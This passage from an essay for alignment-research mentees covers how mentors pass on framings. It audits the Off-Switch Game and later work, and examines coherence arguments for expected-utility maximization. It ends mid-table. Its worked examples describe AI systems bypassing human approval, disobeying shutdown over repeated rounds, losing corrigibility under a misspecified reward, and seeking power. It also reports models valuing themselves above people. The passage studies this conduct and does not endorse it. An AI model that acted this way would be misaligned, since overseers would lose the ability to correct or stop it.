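Ma and colleagues also found that students did better when their topics differed from their mentor's and when they wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. The article gives two inconsistent sizes for the coauthorship effect. Going from no joint papers to all joint papers lowers the log odds of a prize by 1.5 according to the text, but by nearly 3 according to the regression table. Even the smaller drop would cut the odds by more than three quarters.

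A mentee should be cautious about acting on this, because Ma and colleagues matched mentors with other mentors, which doesn't make the students who left a topic comparable with those who stayed. Perhaps more capable students are more willing to leave and would have won prizes anyway.

To explain the mentors' influence, the researchers suggest that future prizewinners pass on tacit skills, such as how to select problems and frame questions, which students then apply to new topics. The researchers did not measure these skills, but if their explanation is right, a student whose papers share no topic with the mentor's may look independent and still pose every problem the way the mentor does.

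A later study, *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024), found that mentees had the greatest long-term impact at a moderate distance from their mentor's topics, which suggests that distance helps only up to a point. Those who outperformed their mentors tended to do so in the mentor's secondary topics and in new ones. Only 1% had more impact than the mentor in the mentor's main topics but less in the secondary ones.

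### Students with two mentors

Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 life scientists who had one mentor for their doctorate and another for their postdoctoral work. They compared the wording of trainees' and mentors' abstracts, excluding joint papers, to estimate how similar their research was. They counted a trainee as successful if the trainee later trained at least one researcher, which 60% never did.

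Liénard and colleagues found that trainees were more likely to succeed if their two mentors did dissimilar work, and also if their own work resembled that of their mentors, especially the postdoctoral one. They conclude that combining two different kinds of expertise helps trainees succeed. They tested whether successful trainees had moved to a more prolific mentor, or into the area of whichever mentor was thriving, but neither explained the result. Their data come from a crowdsourced academic family tree that overrepresents neuroscientists, Americans and recent graduates.

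Ma and colleagues found that resembling a mentor was a disadvantage, but they measured success by prizes rather than by whether a scientist went on to train students. Prizes are rare and may come decades into a career, while training a student mostly shows that someone got a stable research job. Resembling a mentor may help a scientist get a job but make it harder to stand out.

The job result also shows, in real careers, the half of the selection effect in which people leave. Trainees whose work was unlike their mentors' were less likely to stay in academia, though this result is about research topics, not beliefs.

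The advantage of dissimilar mentors is less clear in mathematics, whose methods are closer to those of alignment theory. *A genealogical approach to academic success* covers more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields. Those whose supervisors had dissimilar expertise were more likely to supervise many students later, but also more likely to supervise none. A mentee who combines two lineages may therefore be taking a gamble, at least with their career.

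### Separating influence from selection

*Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* (Liu, Stuart and Azoulay, 2017) starts from the observation that people choose each other for only a few of their characteristics. A young biologist may pick a postdoctoral adviser for the research topic and the location, and find out later that the adviser patents a lot. If postdocs then take up their adviser's patenting habits, influence is a more likely explanation than it would be for a shared research topic, because they didn't choose the adviser for the patenting.

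Choice of topic could also explain why postdocs with patenting advisers patent more themselves. Some kinds of biology are easier to commercialise, and people drawn to them will both find patenting advisers and patent things themselves. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by weighting the postdocs. If 80% of postdocs with a certain background choose a patenting adviser, each of them counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people, and each of the other 20% counts as 1/0.2 = 5. After weighting, the two groups have the same mix of recorded backgrounds, so those backgrounds can no longer explain a difference in patenting. Liu and colleagues still found that advisers passed on the habit. The method cannot correct for anything the records leave out, such as a private ambition to start a company.

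Random assignment does deal with unrecorded differences. Eesley and Wang used it in *Social Influence in Career Choice*, a study of an entrepreneurship class in which chance determined whether each student's mentor was an entrepreneur. Students with entrepreneur mentors became more likely to pursue entrepreneurial careers, for example by joining a young company. Since the students hadn't chosen their mentors, selection cannot explain this. The effect was greatest for students whose parents were not entrepreneurs, perhaps because the others had already heard from their parents what such a mentor would tell them.

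Something similar may happen to people who choose an alignment mentor. A student who joins a stream because they like proving theorems will also hear, every week, what the mentor thinks a dangerous AI would be like, even though they didn't choose the mentor for that view. A student who has already read several rival accounts is probably harder to influence, as the children of entrepreneurs were. But the two studies measured behavior, namely patenting and joining a company, and neither shows whether mentors change how their students pose a problem.

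### Judges who learned to think like economists

The best evidence on that comes from a course for American judges. Starting in 1976, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran two-week economics courses for serving judges at a beachside hotel. Lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, and pro-business foundations and corporations paid for much of the program. Almost half of federal judges had attended by the 1990s. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, used court records to study how the course affected judges.

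The course taught a framing in the sense used here, because it changed which facts bear on a case. A judge who sees punishment as retribution asks what the crime deserves. Under the economic theory of deterrence, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught should exceed what the criminal stands to gain. If the police catch only one burglar in four, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain. The detection rate therefore helps set the sentence, even though it has nothing to do with what the burglar deserves.

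Judges who sign up for an economics course may already like economics. Ash and colleagues therefore compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between judges who attended and judges who didn't. They also made comparisons within the same court and year, where judges receive cases more or less at random. Judges had limited control over when they attended, because the organisers took applicants in order of arrival and usually had too many. Ash and colleagues say they still cannot completely rule out that judges attended just as their views were already changing.

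After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions. They voted against regulatory agencies more often, particularly on labour and environmental issues, and were more likely to send offenders to prison. One judge wrote that the course "helped to provide a principled basis for deciding close cases", as one would expect of a framing. Some of the effect may come from advanced courses that only judges who had taken this one could attend.

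The direction of these results is more dependable than any single figure. In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues reported 20% longer sentences during a period when judges had more discretion. The abstract of their later working paper added more conservative rulings in economic cases and more lenient ones in antitrust, but the abstract of the 2024 manuscript includes neither finding.

The course taught economics and also lent it the authority of famous economists. Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang tried to isolate the effect of authority in an experiment on economists. They showed participants statements by prominent economists and randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream figure, a less mainstream one, or nobody. Participants agreed less when the mainstream name was missing or replaced.

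If someone has usually been right, their endorsement is some evidence for a claim, and a busy reader may reasonably rely on it. This works less well for a framing in alignment theory, because the person who proposed it seldom has a record of tested successes. Mentees could check how much names influence them by asking a friend to remove the names from a few short arguments, then noting how convincing each one seems before looking up who wrote it.

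### How well the evidence transfers to alignment theory

None of these studies followed people who were learning alignment theory, and some of them are more relevant to it than others.

The study of judges applies best to alignment fellowships, and gives moderate support to the idea that a short programme can change how people pose problems. The judges were experienced professionals with lifetime appointments, yet a two-week programme changed their decisions. Alignment fellows spend ten weeks with a mentor, know less at the start, and may need that mentor's recommendation afterwards. Fellows who already share the mentor's framing when they arrive, though, have less to change.

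The evidence that eminent theorists keep outsiders away is weaker. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure, and suggest that entry may be easier where people work alone or in very small groups. Alignment theory is such a field, and proposing a rival definition of an agent doesn't require a laboratory. But the subfields that stayed closed tended to have similar work, close-knit authors and well-placed insiders, as some alignment lineages do. Outsiders to those lineages also seldom have a decisive experiment that could persuade the insiders.

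The studies of mentors and topics apply least well to framings in alignment theory, because a student can change either topic or framing without changing the other. Prizes and jobs are also poor measures of whether a researcher is right, especially in a field with weak feedback, where they could depend heavily on whether senior people like the work. "Leave your mentor's topic" and "find a second mentor in a distant field" may still be good advice, but these studies are weak evidence for it.

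A programme with more good applicants than places could test a mentor's influence directly. It could draw lots among applicants near the cut-off and ask them all, before the draw and a year later, to explain how they would pose the same few problems. People who didn't know who had been admitted would then classify the answers. The programme would need about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share who use the mentor's framing. A single mentor takes far fewer than that, so the study would have to pool many mentors or several years of applicants.

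## Finding the framings in a piece of alignment theory

Few mentees can remember picking up a framing, but they can look for one in a paper their mentor wrote or recommends. One way is an audit in five steps:

1. List the terms the authors leave undefined, including ordinary words they use in a special sense.
2. List what the model leaves out.
3. For each assumption, ask which result would fall without it.
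4. Trace where the assumption entered the lineage, following citations back until they reach an argument for it or run out.
5. Mark the assumption as argued for, adopted for convenience (the authors state it but give no reason to believe it), or never mentioned.

Assumptions that nobody mentions usually deserve the most attention, because nobody has had to defend them.

### The off-switch game in numbers

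*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, is a good paper to audit first. It is short and states many of its assumptions explicitly. Later researchers have dropped several of those assumptions one at a time, so mentees can check their answers against that work.

In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much it is worth to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If the robot waits, the human, who knows what the action is worth, either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot is trying to get the best result for the human.

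Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Waiting for a human who never errs yields 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. So the robot waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the other options, whatever the robot believes. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

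If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting yields 0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20*e* = 6 − 14*e*. This is positive only when *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%. Above that, the robot does better by switching itself off.

A confident robot tolerates far fewer human mistakes. If it gives +10 a probability of 0.95, acting yields 8.5 and waiting yields 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so it will bypass a human who errs more than about one time in ten. That may be what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch.

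The calculation depends on many assumptions. The robot maximizes expected utility. There is only one robot, one human and one decision. The robot is a Cartesian agent, so the switch can stop its action but cannot affect its reasoning. The robot loses no utility by asking the human. It also already aims at what is good for the human, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

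### Names that carry assumptions

The first step of the audit is harder than it sounds, because a familiar word doesn't look undefined. The AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Programmers of the time gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which described what they hoped the code would do. McDermott suggested calling such a part G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 understood anything. Another option was to name it after what the code did, as in NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. According to Jocelyn Ireson-Paine's account of the paper, McDermott admitted to the mistakes he ridiculed.

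Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who also mentors newcomers, applies the complaint to his own field in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024). His list of misleading terms includes "agent", "optimal", "utility" and "reward". In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the training process uses to make some actions more likely. This doesn't establish that the trained system will seek high numbers, although the word "reward" suggests something the system wants. A later version of the essay, *Danger of suggestive terminology*, adds "reasoning" models and "hallucination". Turner estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours because of such words.

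Relabeled in McDermott's way, the off-switch game has two programs, A and B. Program A picks whichever of three options has the highest average score. One option passes the choice to program B, which has access to a number that A doesn't. A picks that option when B's information raises the average score by more than B's mistakes lower it. The new labels don't change whether the theorem is true, but the reader now has to ask whether a future AI would resemble A and whether its supervisors would resemble B.

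The relabelling also shows that "disable the off switch" is a framing, since in the game's payoffs disabling the switch is the same move as acting without asking. A household robot that rinses a plate without permission would count as bypassing the human, even if it would stop as soon as anyone told it to. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out that most people would prefer this robot to one that asks before touching each plate.

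Turner goes further and says that much of the case for AI accidents rests on "subtle word games". His essay lists words but doesn't support this claim by analysing an argument, and several readers objected. One thought it better to police arguments than language, since people can use a loaded word without being confused by it. Turner answered that he generally criticises a term only when he sees a mistake in the reasoning, and that he merely tells his mentees which word he finds more helpful.

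One way to test a disputed word is to replace it and see whether the argument still works. Another reader tried this on Ajeya Cotra's argument that ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover. He thought the argument would still hold if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner disagreed, because without the word he saw less reason to single out particular guesses about an AI's long-term goals. They did not settle the matter, but they traced their disagreement to one step of the argument. Replacing words during a conversation is tiring, and a mentee who can't keep up can instead ask for a concrete example whenever a mentor says "optimizer".

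### Which results depend on which assumptions

Freedman and Gleave extend the off-switch game to many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the −1 action and the human tells it to shut down. In a single round, it would have no reason to refuse. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on and propose the other action, so it disobeys. Freedman and Gleave then fix this by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down". A human who still chooses "shut down" is telling the robot that it has no better action to propose.

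Asking can also burden the human. The confident robot in the earlier example gains only 1 by waiting for a faultless human (9.5 instead of 8.5). If the burden of the interruption outweighs that gain, the robot will act without asking.

Another assumption is that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop it with an example about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The AI assistant has code that works on one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

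| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a human with version 1.0 should refuse, since the average of +3 and −5 is negative. A human with version 2.0 should agree, so the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best policy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational. The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, but Garber and colleagues show that letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the assistant defer less.

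Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, add a second AI system. In their example, two countries' systems detect a threat to undersea cables. With the other system switched off, each gets 5 by waiting for human approval and 4 by acting, so each waits. With both running, they get 6 each if both wait and 3 each if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. A system that expects its rival to act therefore does better by acting too. The example also changes a second assumption by giving each system its own payoffs. But Agrawal and colleagues also prove that systems sharing a payoff may not defer as a group, even if each would defer alone.

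The robot's beliefs can also be wrong from the start. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a robot can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if programmers misspecify the possible reward functions. Suppose a programmer leaves out the possibility that the action is worth −20. The robot is then certain that the action is worth +10, and can only interpret an attempt to stop it as a mistake. This gap is serious because the off switch matters most when the robot has been built wrongly.

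### Where the assumptions came from

The citations in *The Off-Switch Game* lead back through *Corrigibility* to Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that self-preservation helps with most goals, and to a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing suggested turning off a machine's power "at strategic moments". The assumption that the robot serves the human comes instead from the definition of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model that the same four researchers had published in 2016. In it, a human and a robot share a goal that only the human knows.

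For expected-utility maximization, the trail leads to a standard AI textbook, co-written by one of the four, Stuart Russell. Researchers do have arguments for the assumption, known as coherence arguments, but a reader won't find them in the off-switch paper. An audit would mark its main assumptions like this:

| Assumption | Mark | Grounds in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is unsure what the human values | Argued for | People cannot write down their utility function correctly |
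| The human's choices roughly follow a utility function | Adopted for convenience | The authors show that their result needs it |
| The robot maximizes expected utility | Adopted for convenience | It belongs to the "classical AI paradigm" |
| One robot, one human and one decision | Adopted for convenience | The authors want the simplest useful model |
| The human knows whatever the robot knows | Barely mentioned | The authors suggest that the human could be unsure of the robot's plans |
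| Asking costs nothing | Never mentioned | None |
| The robot is a Cartesian agent | Never mentioned | None |

The second row is easy to mark wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the human pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options. That is a reason to think the theorem needs a fairly rational human, but it isn't evidence that people are fairly rational.

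Tracing forward is useful too, because the assumptions critics leave unchanged are often the framing. Freedman and Gleave, Garber and colleagues, and Agrawal and colleagues each changed something important but kept the assumption that the robot maximizes expected utility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by Elliott Thornley that changes the robot's preferences instead. His agent has no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, so it doesn't need to be uncertain about its goal. Thornley's work has its own assumptions. Thorstad argues that one of Thornley's theorems fits an agent that doesn't intrinsically care whether it tried to dodge a shutdown order, and that an agent that cared about people's preferences probably would care.

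### Methods that researchers follow unawares

A list of assumptions can miss the method that produced the paper. Adam Shimi, who worked at the AI company Conjecture on how researchers produce knowledge, calls a method "cached" when someone chose it deliberately but now treats it as part of the subject. One example is the idea that people must prove a statement to learn whether it is true. *Methodological Therapy* (Shimi, 2022) proposes helping researchers notice these habits by discussing their aims, their methods, and how earlier scientists reached similar aims by other means.

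Shimi's team interviewed several alignment researchers, who often named running experiments, formalizing intuitions and proving theorems among their most demanding activities. Shimi replied with cases in which someone had managed without one of these, such as Michael Faraday, who worked out key principles of electromagnetism without formal mathematics. But Faraday relied on careful experiments, and James Clerk Maxwell later supplied the mathematics, so the example suggests only that one person can skip an activity that the field as a whole still needs. Shimi's post is a plan for future work, with no evidence yet that the therapy improves anyone's research.

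His questions are still useful for the off-switch game. The method is to build the smallest game that contains the problem, prove a theorem, and expect the insight to carry over to real systems. Freedman and Gleave used much the same method but warned against that expectation, because small, reasonable changes to the game undid the result. A mentee who has absorbed the method will probably respond by building a slightly larger game. That may be the right response, but the mentee could also run shutdown trials on existing AI systems. The mentee could ask the mentor, "How would you have studied this if you couldn't prove anything?" The answer may reveal a good reason for the method that isn't in the paper.

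### How an audit goes wrong

People tend to list the assumptions they already doubt. Someone who thinks of AI systems as learned characters will write down "maximizes expected utility" but may never notice the assumption that the human in the game knows everything the robot knows. Turner's list has a similar slant, since most of its words make AI sound more like an agent with dangerous aims, and he was already sceptical of arguments that depend on such words. It helps to go through the definitions line by line, swap lists with someone from another lineage, and audit a paper whose conclusion one likes.

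Not every idealization is an error, and some can be replaced without changing the main result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a fallible human by assuming that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the human errs less often when more is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, considered these assumptions often unnatural and replaced them with arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of error. The robot still compares what the human knows with how often the human errs, and 6 − 14*e* is a special case of their general formula. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) changes the set-up again, so that the robot estimates the human's preferences from what the human communicates. In this set-up too, a robot facing a fully rational human never disables the switch.

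Even when a result fails, the damage may be limited. The robots in Freedman and Gleave's altered games mostly paused or sought more information, and were unlikely to carry out the action the human had just rejected. They failed a strict definition of corrigibility but still avoided immediate disaster. So the third step of the audit should end with a note on how badly the result fails, and in which situations.

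An audit has no natural end, because every model leaves out nearly everything. A mentee with ten weeks might spend two afternoons on one, then pick the two or three assumptions whose failure would change what they do next. For someone who plans to spend the fellowship extending the off-switch game, that list should probably include the assumptions of free questions and an all-knowing human, but not the bell curve. Shimi expects that answering even one or two of his questions will help a researcher. He also warns that replacing a method without understanding its purpose can slow research down, so a mentee who doubts an assumption should find out what it made possible before dropping it.

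## Examining the assumption that agents maximize expected utility

Extensions of the off-switch game have changed almost everything in it except the assumption that the robot maximizes expected utility. The case for that assumption rests on a theorem from the 1940s and a claim about what happens to agents that violate its conditions.

### The theorem and the money pump

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied an agent that chooses between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They imposed four conditions, or axioms, on the agent's preferences:

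- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers "X with probability *p*, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability *p*, otherwise Z".
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

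An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities come from the agent's own preferences. Suppose the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a middling outcome and a 70% chance of the best one (otherwise the worst), the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7. A coin toss between the middling outcome and the worst then has an expected utility of 0.35, so the agent must rank it above any lottery with a lower expected utility and below any with a higher one.

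The theorem doesn't imply that an AI will meet its conditions. To argue that it will, people use money pumps. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it likes. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent pays each time and ends up with A again, $3 poorer. Each further round would cost it another $3.

A coherence argument generalizes from this example to the claim that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will accept some avoidable loss. If a very capable AI won't accept avoidable losses, it follows that it will maximize expected utility. But the $3 pump works only on agents whose preferences run in a circle, so the argument needs more than this example to show that agents that violate completeness or independence will also accept avoidable losses.

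### How the argument entered alignment theory

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who set out to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result from a lack of "vulnerabilities" instead of from axioms. Omohundro then argued that such agents would protect themselves and their goals. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized that conclusion as the thesis that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources.

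Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that if people can spot a way in which a much smarter AI wastes what it values, the AI could have spotted and fixed it too. He concluded that we should not expect to predict any particular incoherence in such an AI's behaviour.

Yudkowsky has also said that understanding utility as he does would take "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe", such as working out dozens of times how to pump money from an agent. This resembles Polanyi's account of what a master cannot tell an apprentice. Yudkowsky may be right, but then a mentee who does the exercises and one who reads the theorems have no shared way to settle a disagreement. Thornley's appendix quotes many papers and posts that repeat the claim about coherence theorems, and he says the error went uncorrected for more than a decade.

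The strongest case for the assumption appeals to selection and doesn't need a theorem about all possible agents. *Agency and Coherence* imagines a population of replicators with random reflexes, some of which turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. Those replicators waste effort, so the ones without such loops should do better. Training can work in a similar way. A coding agent that keeps undoing its own edits will run out of time before the program passes its tests, and training on test results will make that habit rarer.

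Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accordingly argues for a pressure towards coherence rather than a guarantee of it. Karwowski and Douglas (2026) give a related mathematical result in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*. They study systems that first learn from recorded behaviour and then choose actions based on what usually accompanies success. They prove that further reinforcement learning on such a system's own actions reduces one kind of incoherence and improves the system's results.

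### Shah: any behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, accepted that a superintelligent AI would look like an expected-utility maximizer but denied that we learn anything from this. His *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) formalizes the trick mentioned earlier of assigning value to whatever the agent did. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action. Define *U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would in fact take *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise. The agent then scores 1 at every step, and no other behavior can score higher.

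Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. It perfectly maximizes a utility function, and nobody can pump money from it, but it has no goal in the ordinary sense. So maximizing expected utility doesn't imply pursuing a goal, and the frightening conclusions about self-preservation depend on the agent having one. Shah points out that Omohundro started with an AI that already has goals and asked what it would do next.

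Defenders reply that nobody is going to build a twitching robot, and that training on outcomes would remove any tendency to twitch or run in circles. Shah agrees about the robot, but he thinks this reply relies on facts about people and training, so it should be defended on those facts and not presented with the certainty of a theorem. He has since written that there are plausible arguments for expecting goal-directed AI that don't depend on coherence. People still disagree about how often the theorem had been used to support more than it proves. Some defenders say Yudkowsky only meant that a goal-directed agent must maximize expected utility. But readers did come away with the stronger version, and Ben Garfinkel later used the episode in judging Yudkowsky's track record.

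### Ngo: coherent about what?

To call behaviour incoherent, one has to specify what the agent is assumed to rank. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, compares ranking world-states, which are snapshots of the world at one moment, with ranking world-trajectories, which are whole histories of the world.

His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. This looks like the money pump if the traveller ranks states, but a traveller who ranks histories may simply like round trips. If we allow rankings of histories, no behaviour could count as incoherent, which is Shah's result again.

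Requiring the agent to rank states would make the claim testable, but Ngo gives two reasons against it. First, people have sensible goals that can't be judged from the state of the world at a single moment, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. In any given year, there may be no record of whether somebody read it the year before. Second, the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because he is older and has new memories. We ignore such differences because they don't matter to us, but no theorem requires an AI to ignore them. Ngo later added a note saying he was no longer confident in his two definitions but stood by the broad argument.

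Narrowing the claim avoids both problems. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) considers a world without chance and looks only at how an agent values the state at some final time. Behaviour can be incoherent in this setting. Suppose an agent could end in either state A or state B from each of two starting points, and it goes to A from one and to B from the other. Then it can't have the same strict preference between A and B in both cases.

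Someone who uses this version still needs a reason to think that an AI will care only about the final state. Training provides part of that reason, since a test suite checks the finished program and not how the agent wrote it. But developers also train models on how they behave while doing a task, such as by training them to refuse certain requests. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) argues that an agent with preferences about its own actions can be as competitive as one that cares only about results, and safer. For example, a trading system could value both making a profit and never lying to a client. Experiments would be needed to find out whether such preferences would survive heavy training for profit.

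### Thornley: an agent that cannot compare everything

Thornley challenges the argument on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference with the dollar added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, meaning that it neither prefers one option nor values them equally. Completeness rules out such gaps, so an agent that has them cannot be an expected-utility maximizer.

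The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for gaps too. The agent has the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album for both, and the agent may accept, since it has no preference either way. The trader then offers just the egg for the album, and the agent may accept again, leaving it with the egg it started with but without the dollar.

But the agent does not have to make both trades. It can protect itself with a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has turned down the egg with the dollar, it will not take the egg alone, so it keeps the album.

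The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades. Suppose the agent gives up A and must then choose between B and C. The policy could make it act against its preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A, and the agent preferred B to C. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw the choice would have kept A. If the agent couldn't foresee it, Thornley blames the loss on its ignorance rather than its preferences.

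He also went through the theorems people cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention avoidable losses. The "Dutch book" results do, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns avoidable losses in choosing actions, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Shah replied with his own short theorem that an agent's preferences contain no cycles if it puts a price on every swap and no sequence of swaps can extract money from it. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. Shah then agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but he called that sense "pretty weird" and denied that the criticism was new. Another reader thought the post was simply wrong and wanted a more compelling argument against completeness itself.

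That request is fair, because Thornley shows only that a capable agent could have gaps, not that it will. Perhaps training tends to close them. His policy also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, and someone would have to test whether real systems learn to do that. Whether capable agents will have gaps matters for design, because Thornley's earlier proposal, an agent with no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time, depends on a preferential gap. A mentee who had learned that capable agents must have complete preferences would have dismissed the proposal without reading further.

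*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* and *Savage Without Monotonicity*, both from 2026, examine the converse question of whether expected utility maximizers avoid every loss. They concern Leonard Savage's version of the theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences. Savage's axioms allow an event of positive probability to consist of infinitely many pieces that each have probability zero. If an option is improved by 1 unit of utility on the first piece, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, the new option is better wherever the event occurs. But the first thousand pieces together have probability zero, and the gain on every later piece is below 1/1,000, so the expected gain is also below 1/1,000. The same reasoning with the first million pieces puts it below 1/1,000,000, and so on, so the expected gain is zero and the maximizer is indifferent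 between the two options. No trader could exploit this in practice, since the example needs infinitely many cases, but it shows that even in theory an agent can maximize expected utility and still pass up a sure improvement.

### Turner: from theorems to doubts

Alex Turner, whose complaints about suggestive names came up in the audit of the off-switch game, first made his reputation with work that used the utility framing. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which he wrote with Shah and three others, formalized the idea that most goals favour keeping one's options open.

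For example, an agent might be able to either shut down, which leaves it in one final state, or stay on and later choose among three others. If we assign four different rewards to these four states at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal for three quarters of the assignments. With 99 states available to an agent that stays on, the figure is 99%. This result comes from counting the states each choice leaves available and doesn't depend on the agent having a particular goal.

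Turner later objected publicly to treating such results as evidence about real AI systems. The proofs are about optimal policies, which by definition get the highest possible reward, whereas training only makes a network better than it was. The proofs also treat reward as the agent's goal, which Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" disputes. His later list of misleading terms includes "optimal" and "reward", both of which are central to his own paper.

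His case shows how someone can leave a framing. He stopped believing in the step from the theorems to trained networks, which the theorems had never covered, though he found no error in the theorems themselves. He knew exactly where that step was because he had written the definitions. Kuhn would have recognised this as an advantage of narrow training. His change of mind took years, but a mentee can ask in the first week which sentence of a paper connects its theorem to a system that somebody might train.

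Turner's change of mind doesn't mean that AI systems won't seek power. Training on long tasks may well favour agents that keep their options open, but researchers would have to study training to establish this, because the counting argument doesn't show it.

### Two tests on current models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have preferences that fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering A or B. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, to estimate how often a model preferred each one.

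They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies along a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time.

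Larger models gave more decisive answers, and their preferences fitted a utility function better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in these models "in a meaningful sense", and report that some models valued themselves more than people.

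The design limits what we can conclude. The models stated preferences about sentences and did not have to act on those preferences or give anything up. A model that had learned which events people generally welcome might rank the sentences consistently without trying to bring about any of those events. The forced choice also can't detect Thornley's gaps, because a model with a gap still has to answer A or B. To find one, the researchers would have to improve an option slightly and see whether the answers shift.

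Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, from Anthropic and its fellows programme, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. They asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time, as if pursuing the wrong goal, or differently each time. They split a model's error into bias, its average deviation from the right answer, and variance, its scatter around its own average:

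error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10:

| A model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
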